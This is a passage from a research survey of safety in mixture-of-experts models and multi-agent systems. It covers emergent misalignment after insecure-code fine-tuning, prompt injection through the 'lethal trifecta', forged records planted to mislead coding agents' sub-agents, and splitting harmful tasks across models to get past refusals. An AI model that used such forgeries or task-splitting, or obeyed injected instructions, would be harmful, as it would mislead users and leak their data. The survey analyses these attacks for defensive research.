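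Many recent models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router chooses. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) gave only these experts extra safety training. This cut DeepSeekMoE-16B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 61.3% to 8.5%, with little loss of skill. Compliance with disguised requests fell only from 70.1% to 46.8%, and after malicious fine-tuning, compliance was still 86.5%, compared with 94.1% without the method. The layer adds a shared expert's output to those of the other experts, which can outweigh it.

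### Sparsity and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In a mixture-of-experts model, training on insecure code might mainly change the experts that handle code. If so, sparser models, which use a smaller share of their experts for each token, should be less affected.

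In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reported this pattern in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. *We Tried to Break Nemotron's Alignment*, a 2026 hackathon project, fine-tuned another sparse model on insecure code. At most 0.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o in the original experiment. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) offer a possible reason in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They found that sparser models tend to have internal features that each represent one thing, which might make it easier to change one behaviour without disturbing others.

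Sparsity may not protect large models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and they were the only instruction-tuned models tested with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment increased with size, and the researchers conclude that size matters more than architecture. The evidence that sparsity protects comes from two studies of models with under 50 billion parameters. One tested three models, and the other used a single run per condition.

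Schreiber and Goldstein also found a simpler protection, which is to stop training early. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned more broadly. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

### Safe answers from unsafe experts

Unlike an expert inside a layer, an adapter can be tested alone, because adding it to the base model gives a complete model that answers requests. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a safer model out of adapters trained only on harmful answers. They call their method SafeMoE, the same name as Kim and colleagues' unrelated method.

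They started with Mistral-7B and trained a separate adapter on each of up to 18 categories of harm, such as cybercrime or economic crime. They then froze the adapters and trained only a router, using 800 answers from GPT-4 that were safe but still informative. In each layer, the router picks two adapters for each token. If $W$ holds the base model's weights and $B_iA_i$ the change made by adapter $i$, the layer computes

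$$h = Wx + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }2} w_i\,B_iA_i\,x ,$$

where the $w_i$ are the router's weights.

GPT-4o judged 17.4% of the base model's answers to harmful requests to be safe. With the router and four unsafe adapters, the figure was 86.5%, and with all 18 adapters it was 90.8%. The router was trained on safe answers in only four of the categories, but safety improved in every category. The answers' informativeness score also rose from 5.6 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale.

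To find out where the improvement came from, Hashemzadeh and colleagues changed the adapters and kept the router's training the same. They also tried training the base model directly on safe answers. The table gives averages over the four categories used to train the router:

| System | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 5.4 |
| Base model trained on 800 safe answers | 16% | 1.7 |
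| Base model trained on 8,000 safe answers | 74% | 6.5 |
| Router and general-knowledge adapters | 16% | 2.0 |
| Router and adapters trained to refuse | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| Router and unsafe adapters | 83% | 7.5 |
| Router and adapters trained on 8,000 safe answers | 88% | 8.2 |

The unsafe adapters did almost as well as those trained on thousands of safe answers. The router only chooses and weights the adapters, so it can't supply knowledge itself. The comparison doesn't show that harmful data is better than harmless data on the same subjects, since the general-knowledge adapters covered different subjects. Hashemzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they use harmful data because it is plentiful.

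Unsafe parts can combine into a safe system. Water at 10 °C is too cold for a bath and water at 70 °C scalds, but mixing equal amounts gives water at 40 °C. Switching between unsafe parts can also be safe. For example, alternating between the two unstable systems every second produced a stable one.

Switching adapters between tokens seems to affect safety. When the router chose one adapter for each token and used it in every layer, 84% of answers were safe. When it chose one adapter for the whole response, the answers became unsafe. Choosing once per response is like routing between whole models, where the system can only give answers that one of its components would have given.

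The finished model did worse than the base model on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. An automated attack succeeded 1% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 25% of the time on another. The harmful knowledge also remains in the adapters. Anyone who has the weights can bypass the router or merge an unsafe adapter into the base model, so Hashemzadeh and colleagues restrict who can obtain the weights.

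## Can agents that are each harmless reach a forbidden outcome together?

A router uses only a few components at a time, whereas agents working together can pool all their capabilities. Spera models such a team by listing the capabilities of each agent (what it can do or has access to) and combining the lists. The team is safe if the combined list doesn't make any forbidden outcome possible.

### Rules with several preconditions

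In Spera's model, rules determine which capabilities make others possible. A rule has one or more preconditions and fires only when all of them are present. In a system for booking trips, for example, understanding a customer's request is enough to search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. Finding the best price requires both searches and the customer's profile. With the best price, the system can book a hotel, and if it has also checked the visa requirements, it can book a flight.

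If an agent starts with a set of capabilities $A$, the closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is everything it can eventually reach. To compute it, we start with $A$, fire every rule whose preconditions are present, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. Given a set $F$ of forbidden outcomes, $A$ is safe when

$$\mathrm{cl}(A)\cap F=\varnothing .$$

Suppose a company doesn't want its agents to book anything. One agent understands requests but can't see profiles, so it can search and check visas but can't find the best price. Another agent has only the profiles, which aren't enough to trigger any rule. Neither agent can book anything alone, but if they pool their capabilities, three rounds of applying the rules lead to two forbidden bookings.

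Spera's proof uses the smallest possible case, with three capabilities and one rule:

$$\{u_1,u_2\}\to f .$$

Suppose one agent holds $u_1$, another holds $u_2$, and a rule produces the forbidden outcome $f$ from $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. Neither agent can apply the rule alone, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\}$ and $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\}$, and both agents are safe. Together they can reach $f$, because $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$. The safe sets are therefore not closed under union.

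Agents that are each harmless can't reach a forbidden outcome together if every rule has a single precondition. The team then reaches any outcome through a chain of rules that starts from one capability, and the agent with that capability could have followed the chain alone.

Spera concludes that checking components one at a time can't guarantee a safe system, however carefully engineers design them. That is true if each check produces only the verdict "safe". But if it lists the agent's capabilities, anyone who knows the rules can combine the lists and compute the closure without testing the team. For the same reason, the inspector of the two valves needed to record their maximum release.

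### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together reach a forbidden outcome, but no smaller subset does. The set $\{u_1,u_2\}$ in the proof above is one. Spera shows that a team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set.

Every unsafe team has a minimal unsafe set of capabilities, which we can find by removing capabilities one at a time until removing any other would make the rest safe. Conversely, adding capabilities never shrinks the closure, so any team whose capabilities contain an unsafe set is also unsafe.

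Pooling safe agents always produces a safe team if and only if every minimal unsafe set has only one member. In that case, no safe agent holds any of those members, so no team of safe agents does either. If some minimal unsafe set has two or more members, we can divide it between two agents so that each is safe alone but the team is unsafe.

Testing agents in pairs isn't enough either. If a minimal unsafe set has five members and five agents hold one each, any four of them are safe together. The tank with three valves had the same problem, since any two valves were safe together.

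### What is fast to check and what is not

Computing a closure is fast. Spera's algorithm counts how many preconditions each rule still lacks and fires the rule when the count reaches zero. With $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ preconditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to $n+mk$. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with three preconditions each, that is about 16,000 elementary steps.

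There is a fast way to decide whether a given set is minimally unsafe. One closure calculation shows whether the set is unsafe, and one more for each member shows whether the set becomes safe without it, so a set of ten capabilities takes eleven calculations. Spera also states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. Because a fast method exists, the claim could be true only if P = NP, which almost nobody expects.

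Finding minimal unsafe sets or listing them all can be hard. Suppose the forbidden outcome is getting through 20 locked doors, and each door opens with either its own key or its own code. A minimal unsafe set contains either the key or the code for each door, so there are $2^{20}$ such sets, more than a million. If some keys open several doors, finding the smallest collection that opens every door is a version of the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

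Spera proposes computing the full list of minimal unsafe sets once and checking each new team against it. This works well when the list is short. When the list is long, engineers can still check any particular team by pooling its capabilities and computing one closure.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a minimal unsafe set with three members. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. An attacker can therefore put a command in an email or on a web page, an attack called prompt injection, and the agent may fetch private data and send it out. Writing $p$ for private data, $q$ for untrusted content and $s$ for sending, the rule is

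$$\{p,q,s\}\to\text{leak}.$$

If this is the only rule, any two of the three capabilities are safe together. An agent with $p$ and $q$ may obey the attacker but can't send anything out. An agent with $p$ and $s$ could send private data but never reads the attacker's command, and an agent with $q$ and $s$ has nothing private to send.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule with slightly broader categories. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session. It may process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, or change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Meta describes three ways to make an email assistant follow the rule:

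| What the assistant keeps | What its designers restrict | How |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | Communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft |
| Private data and communication | Untrusted content | It reads mail only from trusted senders |
| Untrusted content and communication | Private data | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data |

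Meta drew on Willison's post and on a rule from Google's Chromium browser project. Under that rule, Chromium code should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, traces the rule to 2019.

The three pairs are safe only against the outcome the rule describes. Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's category of changing state adds other kinds of damage. But an agent that reads untrusted content and can edit a public website could deface it without any private data. Meta's rule allows this pair of capabilities only if the website doesn't count as a sensitive system. If defacement is forbidden, the two capabilities form a minimal unsafe set. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes or less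 serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

A team can break the Rule of Two even if every agent in it follows the rule. Suppose one agent reads private files and incoming mail but can't send anything outside the team. Another reads private files and sends mail but never sees untrusted content directly. If the first agent passes on a summary that contains an attacker's command, the team has all three properties, because it reads private data, takes in untrusted content and can send mail. So the limit has to apply to the whole team, unless the designers isolate the agents from each other.

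Users can create the same problem by connecting tools from different suppliers. A single tool may supply several capabilities. An email tool gives an agent access to private data and also exposes it to messages from anyone. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all three, since it could read public comments, read private code and publish changes. Suppliers can fix their own products, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out, but they can't control what users combine those products with.

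### How common joint dependencies are

Spera analysed 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how often real tasks involve rules with several preconditions. In 42.6% of the records (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed several capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

The 42.6% shows that models in which every rule has one precondition would misdescribe many ordinary tasks. It does not estimate how often safe agents form unsafe teams, because Spera did not look for forbidden outcomes in these records. A joint dependency is not in itself harmful. Finding the best price for a trip, for example, has three preconditions, and nobody is worse off when all three are met.

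The 42.6% figure also depends on how Spera identified the dependencies. TaskBench comes with dependency labels, but a program inferred those for ToolBench. Two people who labelled a 10% sample by hand agreed well with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the program may still over- or undercount. Planned checks on two other benchmarks had no results yet. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) reports the same 42.6% for agent sessions in a telecommunications deployment, which conflicts with the original description of the data.

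Spera also compared ways of planning the tasks. On records in which tools responded at different times, an ordinary workflow planner started steps before all their preconditions were ready in 38.2% of cases with joint dependencies. A planner built on closure never did, which is guaranteed mathematically. These errors concern the order of work, so they are evidence about reliability, not about whether agents reach forbidden outcomes.

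### Objections to the model

Spera grants that the central observation is old. Logicians have long known that rules with several preconditions, called Horn clauses, can combine facts to reach conclusions that no smaller set of those facts supports. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. Spera's Datalog paper makes the link exact by translating the model into a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. When a team's rules change, one can then use the methods database researchers developed for updating answers. Spera contributes a description of agents that makes these older tools usable, rather than a newly discovered kind of failure.

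A more practical objection is that someone has to know the rules in advance. If the list leaves out a rule, the closure can look safe when the team is not. Willison's examples of data theft through the trifecta go back to ChatGPT in April 2023, more than two years before the post that named the trifecta. An analyst who had not thought of the rule would have approved those systems. When engineers add a tool, one closure calculation shows whether the team can now reach a forbidden outcome, but only under the rules they have listed.

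The model also assumes that agents never lose a capability, so it can raise false alarms. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the internet, permanently gives up the ability to communicate, and then opens internal systems. The agent never has all three properties at once, yet its closure over the session includes the leak. Engineers could avoid this false alarm by computing a separate closure for each stage, but they would still have to count the agent as exposed to untrusted content, because the text it read earlier remains in its context.

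Protective components don't fit the model easily either. The float valve made an unsafe tank safe, but Spera proves that adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. An engineer would have to represent a filter as removing a rule or a capability, and would need evidence that the filter does remove it. A filter that stops 95% of attacks leaves the rule in place, because the model records only whether an outcome is possible. Similarly, Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep looking for the 5% that get through.

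### Splitting a task between two models

In the cases so far, a team's designers or users combined the agents, but an attacker can also do this. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied people who use two unconnected models for one harmful task. The capable model refuses the task, while the weaker one doesn't refuse but can't do it well. In Spera's terms, the harm has two preconditions, skill and willingness, and each model lacks one. By splitting the task, a person can get both without tricking the capable model into breaking its rules.

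In a test of writing code with deliberate security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while each alone succeeded about 3% of the time or less. Splitting the task into the same steps for a single model made little difference, so the gain came from combining the models. In another programming test, the best combination succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model.

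Not every model in the study was safe alone. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of the tests with flawed code, and combining it with Claude 3 Opus raised that to 50%. The weak models that were safe alone were safe only because they lacked skill, and that kind of safety disappears as models improve.

Jones and colleagues used models available in early 2024, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the rates don't carry over to current systems. Another language model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues also did little to get around the capable models' refusals directly, and a determined attacker might have done better that way.

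The results still matter for testing before release, because a capable model that never gives a harmful answer can pass every test and yet supply the difficult part of a harmful task. The safety verdict can also change even if the model doesn't, because someone else may release another model that can be combined with it. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test models in combination and keep doing so after release.

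### Facts that are private only together

Information can combine in the same way as skills. Suppose one agent tells callers each customer's number, and another tells them what the customer with a given number has bought. Neither answer reveals much alone, but anyone who has both can tell that a named person bought a blood pressure monitor and may be worried about their heart.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this in 119 invented scenarios. They gave each agent a table that was harmless alone and had another model question the agents in turn. Combining the answers revealed something sensitive in some scenarios and produced a harmless, useful conclusion in others, so agents that refused every question would also fail. The questioner started with a correct plan for what to ask, so the leak rates are close to a worst case for that questioner.

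Patil and colleagues compared several defences. The simplest was for each agent to reason step by step about its own data. In a stronger defence, each agent estimated what the questioner already knew and might be trying to find out. In another, the agents shared their records of past questions and voted, and a single vote was enough to block an answer. The table gives the percentage of sensitive conclusions that the questioner failed to reach, followed by the percentage of harmless ones it reached:

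| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about own data | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Estimating the questioner's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Sharing records and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With the simplest defence, the questioner reached 68.9% of the sensitive conclusions from the Qwen agents and the same share of the harmless ones. For Gemini, both figures were 65.9%. These agents apparently treated the two kinds of case alike, and the questioner probably missed the remaining conclusions for reasons unrelated to privacy. The GPT-5 agents did distinguish between them, and the questioner reached 29.5% of the sensitive conclusions and 63.6% of the harmless ones.

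Patil and colleagues also told agents which combinations of facts were sensitive, much like a list of minimal unsafe sets. With that list and a record of past questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of the sensitive conclusions while still allowing 64% of the harmless ones. The same information hardly helped the other two models. Qwen blocked 29.8% of the sensitive conclusions and Gemini blocked 39.1%. An agent benefits from knowing the forbidden combinations only if it can recognise that its next answer would complete one.

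Patil and colleagues consider sharing and voting the best overall compromise, and it had the highest average of the two percentages for Qwen and Gemini. For GPT-5, the list and the record of questions alone did slightly better. Qwen blocked the most sensitive conclusions (97.1%) when a single agent voted several times on its own answer, but it then allowed only 57.4% of the harmless ones. No defence blocked every leak. Under each model's strongest-blocking defence, the questioner missed 38% to 47% of the harmless conclusions, compared with 30% to 34% under sharing and voting.

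## What happens to safety when one agent relies on another's work?

Agents can also fail together without pooling capabilities if one makes a mistake and another builds on it. When an orchestrator asks a sub-agent to search files, it usually receives only the sub-agent's report, so its answer depends on how carefully the sub-agent read the files.

### Adding up the steps

A simple bound limits how often a chain of agents fails. Let $p_i$ be the probability that step $i$ fails, given that every earlier step went well. Then

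$$P(\text{some step fails}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\;\le\; p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n .$$

If ten steps each fail 1% of the time, the chain fails at most 10% of the time (more precisely, 9.6%). The steps don't have to be independent, because each $p_i$ takes the earlier steps into account. But this bound applies only if the result is safe whenever every step goes well. The Mars Polar Lander did not meet this condition, because it crashed even though every part performed as specified.

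The hard part is measuring the rates. Each $p_i$ must be measured on the inputs the component receives in the chain, which may differ from those used to test it alone. Suppose an agent misreads 0.1% of genuine documents and 50% of forged ones. On a test set with 1% forgeries, it fails about 0.6% of the time. If an attacker fills half of a folder with forgeries, the same agent fails on about 25% of the documents in it.

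Error rates vary widely even without an attacker. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), GPT-4o planned tasks for other agents to carry out. It introduced errors in 11% of cases on one set of problems and 40% on another.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same task with and without an injected error and estimated how much each agent's output changed when its input did. They combined these estimates along the chain to predict the effect on the final output. Across three Qwen models, the predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps, but they were only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. The predictions describe how much the content changes, not how often the system fails,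 so they can't supply the $p_i$.

Giving the same factual error to every agent that read the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Giving it to one agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points.

### A forged record among the files

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a store of files that contained forgeries. They invented 180 facts and asked the agents a question about each, with two possible answers. The genuine record always stayed in the store. Most forgeries had two flaws a careful reader could notice: they were dated before the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. They counted an answer as harmful if the agent gave the forger's answer to a question it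 had answered correctly without the forgery.

The orchestrator either searched the files itself or delegated the search to a cheaper sub-agent. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent, while Codex used GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. Wang and Mannby left both products unmodified. To make the orchestrator delegate, they took away its file tools in Claude Code, but in Codex they could only instruct it to delegate. For some forgeries, they also tested the cheaper model alone and a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator.

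The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 180. A dash marks a test that they did not run.

| Product | Forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Delegating to weaker model | Delegating to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
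| Claude Code | Correction notice without flaws | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Several forgeries combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice without flaws | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Repeated false reports | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The archivist's note was signed with a senior title and said that people had misread the genuine record. An attacker only has to be able to put such a file where an agent will read it. Forgeries that openly gave the agent instructions failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried them.

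Delegation alone did not cause the errors. When the store contained no forgery, delegating produced no harmful answers in either product, and delegating to an equally strong model produced almost none. In a small test program that Wang and Mannby built themselves, Opus 4.6 made 4 errors when it delegated to a copy of itself, 98 with gpt-4o-mini as the sub-agent, 118 with GPT-3.5-turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. Since gpt-oss-20b is much newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, newer models do not always read more carefully.

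How a report is delivered also affects whether the receiving model accepts it. The same false report persuaded the model 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when it arrived as a message from a fellow agent.

### Warnings that get lost on the way

Claude Code's records include the sub-agent's reports, so Wang and Mannby could check what the sub-agent had told the orchestrator. With the combined forgeries, an orchestrator that read the files itself pointed out the missing provenance (evidence of where a record came from) in all 180 runs. The weaker sub-agent's reports mentioned it in only 96.

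The orchestrator gave the harmful answer in 54 of 84 runs when the report left out the warning, and still did in 21 of 96 when the report included it. The orchestrator was therefore partly at fault, since it had rejected nearly all the same forgeries when it read them itself. With the archivist's note, the reports kept the warning in only 55 runs, but harmful answers were not significantly more common when the warning was missing. These are correlations, because nobody controlled what the sub-agent put in its reports.

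*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that handoffs between agents often degrade provenance information, so later agents can't trace where a value came from. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), information about what the user permitted can also be lost. The orchestrator summarises the task, and the sub-agent receives part of the summary. When the sub-agent calls a tool, its credentials may identify the software but not the user, so the tool can confirm that the software is allowed to act but not that the user wanted this action.

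*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied chains of agents that process financial figures, where each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The probability that an error escapes correction rose from 24.6% at an early handoff to 89.3% at a late one. A check near the start of such a chain can therefore catch errors that a later check would miss.

Wang and Mannby also simulated a longer chain, in which an attacker misled a worker and the worker reported to a stronger model. The five strong models tested in the final role repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 cases where the attacker had fooled the worker. When they could see the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases, although the workers were still wrong as often as before.

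To explain the results, Wang and Mannby propose that delegation suppresses verification, because an orchestrator that delegates can still check the evidence but no longer has an occasion to. With the combined forgeries, the Claude Code orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched for itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this explanation a hypothesis because delegating also changes what the orchestrator sees. They have not tested it, which would require keeping the delegation and either forcing or forbidding one check of the original record.

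Their trial of defences fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Without a defence, 15 of 40 answers were harmful. A verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The sample is too small to show which verifier works better. When the orchestrator had to read the record itself, no answers were harmful, but having the stronger model read everything loses much of the saving that makes delegation attractive.

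### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that it is. With the archivist's note, Claude Code made 20 errors, close to the weaker model's 22. But only 5 of the 20 were on facts that the weaker model had missed when working alone, so the system did not simply repeat the weaker model's errors. With the combined forgeries, the system made 75 errors, a little over half of the weaker model's 136, which put its safety well between that of the two models.

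Delegation adds errors when a forgery fools the sub-agent but would not have fooled the orchestrator. Adding a weaker sub-agent made almost no difference when the orchestrator already failed alone. When the forged corrections lacked the two flaws that could expose them, Claude Code's orchestrator accepted 175 by itself and 173 after delegating. Wang and Mannby emphasise that orchestrators reading alone made only two errors in 1,080 runs, but that total covers only forgeries that the orchestrators were good at spotting. Across all five Codex rows in the table, the orchestrator alone made 451 errors in 900 runs.

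The attack's success also depends on the setting. In small trials with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, orchestrators made 8, 10 and 14 errors in 20 respectively when they delegated, and none when they worked alone. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single text search.

A system can also be less safe than its weakest agent. In the small test program, GPT-5.5 made no errors alone but 6 in 180 when it delegated to a copy of itself. If each step in a ten-step chain fails 1% of the time, the whole chain can fail almost 10% of the time. Agents that are harmless alone may also have capabilities that are dangerous when combined.

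The weakest agent can also differ with the kind of falsehood. In simulations with 18 models, those that gave in most often to a forged document tended to give in least often to another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 always gave in to the document and never to the claim, while Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the document 8% of the time and to the claim 51% of the time. An engineer choosing the safer of these two would need to know which kind of falsehood the system will face.

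The findings support a narrower rule, that a careless reader should not be placed between a careful reader and the evidence. Wang and Mannby give engineers the same advice.

### From a pair of agents to a network

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai et al., 2025) sorts the risks of interaction into three levels. Micro-level risks arise in direct exchanges between a few agents, typically two to five. In prompt infection, for example, a model takes an instruction or bias in another model's output as valid input and passes it on. In semantic drift, repeated paraphrasing slowly changes what a term means.

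Meso-level risks arise among dozens or hundreds of agents. Similar models may converge too early on a wrong answer, or errors may build up as agents reuse one another's work. Macro-level risks, such as collusion and polarisation, affect the whole network, and correcting individual agents no longer restores the network.

Bisconti and colleagues use the term Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon for the boundary beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even though each one remains aligned. They propose that its position depends on who communicates with whom, how hard the agents' reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals drift apart. They suggest ways to measure these, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. But they give no threshold, and they describe the framework as conceptual and not yet validated by experiments.

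Under the taxonomy's definition, tests of single models can't reveal an emergent risk. The forged records don't clearly meet that definition, because testing Haiku 4.5 alone on the same files did reveal the danger, although a developer who tested only the orchestrator would have missed it. Some of the micro-level risks, including telling users what they want to hear, also occur in models working alone. For now, the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than for predicting when a group will fail.

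### When a second agent helps

Relying on another agent can also prevent errors. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a single handoff. One model drafted an answer, and another gave the final answer with or without seeing the draft. They tested five receiving models on five sets of questions.

Drafts often helped with questions that the second model would have got wrong. But in the 2,667 cases where it could answer correctly from its own evidence, seeing the draft led it to a wrong answer 297 times (11.1%). For one model and set of questions, the rate was 32%. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these cases, and in 77 the model had copied the draft's particular mistake. When the second model had its own evidence, the gains and losses from seeing a draft nearly cancelled out, with an average change of −0.6 percentage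 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3).

Wrong drafts still did damage when the second model answered before seeing the draft, when the draft was labelled as unverified, or when the model was told to put the evidence first. This seems to conflict with the simulated chain, in which access to the source removed every error. But the questions in that chain were about one short passage, while many of the questions here required combining several, and the models were different. Access to the source may protect an agent only if the agent can use the source easily.

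Filtering out bad drafts helps only if the filter can recognise them, because discarding correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. On a set of database questions where 61% of the drafts were wrong, a filter would do more good than harm if at least 66% of the drafts it removed were wrong. On an easier set, where 13% of the drafts were wrong, at least 94% of the removed drafts would have to be wrong.

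Whether an agent benefits from working with others may depend on how well it uses corrections. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) found that collaboration reduced false statements from GPT-5.4-mini but increased them for other models, most of all Llama-3.2-3B. When the researchers showed each model its own errors, GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53%, while Llama did not improve. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash could use corrections, but collaboration still led it to invent more facts on one test. Collaborating agents also have to find the errors, which the correction test did not require.

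Agents also have to share what they know. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts favoring the better one were split among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time, although one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In another experiment, agents too readily believed a source that lied. Anthropic points out that just making agents more or less trusting would improve one of these results and worsen the other.

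How designers organise a team of agents matters more than its size. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on the same tools and computing budget. The teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the last. By their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked them. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* found that loosely organised chains did worse than one competent model, while clear roles and accountable handoffs improved accuracy.

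Simple rules can also help. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated people ordering food together, each through a separate agent. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

Checks work best when the error is easy to define. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes research papers. In five runs, the team's checks stopped 85 errors, such as citations that pointed nowhere and tables too wide for their column, and the agent responsible fixed each one. But the checks were sometimes wrong.

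Mathematics allows a much stronger check. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An agent could build on another's result without judging that agent's reliability, because a false proof would not pass. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes its statement, so the agents also worked in isolated environments under separate monitoring.

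## Would a large system built from aligned assistants be aligned?

An AI system is aligned, in the sense used here, if it tries to do what the people it works for want. No tool can check this the way Lean can check a proof. Once AI systems take on work that people can't judge, trainers can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. One proposed remedy is to build a stronger supervisor out of many weaker assistants that people already trust. This works only if combining aligned assistants produces an aligned system.

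### Amplify, distil, repeat

The best-known proposal of this kind is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano developed while at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents it as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly.

It starts with a weak assistant, $M_0$. A person takes a question that is too hard for it, splits the question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the assistant and puts the answers together. To decide whether a city should build a tram line, the person might ask one copy to estimate the cost and another to estimate the number of passengers. This step is amplification, because the person and the copies can do more together than either could alone. But the group is slow, so developers train a new model, $M_1$, to give the answers the group would have given.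 That step is distillation. The person then works with copies of $M_1$, and the cycle repeats. Writing $H$ for the person,

$$M_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, M_n)\big).$$

If the person consults two copies each time, $M_{10}$ imitates a tree of 1,023 people with 1,024 copies of $M_0$ at the bottom, but each round of training needs only one person and two copies.

The argument for safety is an induction with three premises:

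- $M_0$ is aligned.
- If $M_n$ is aligned, so is the group made of the person and its copies.
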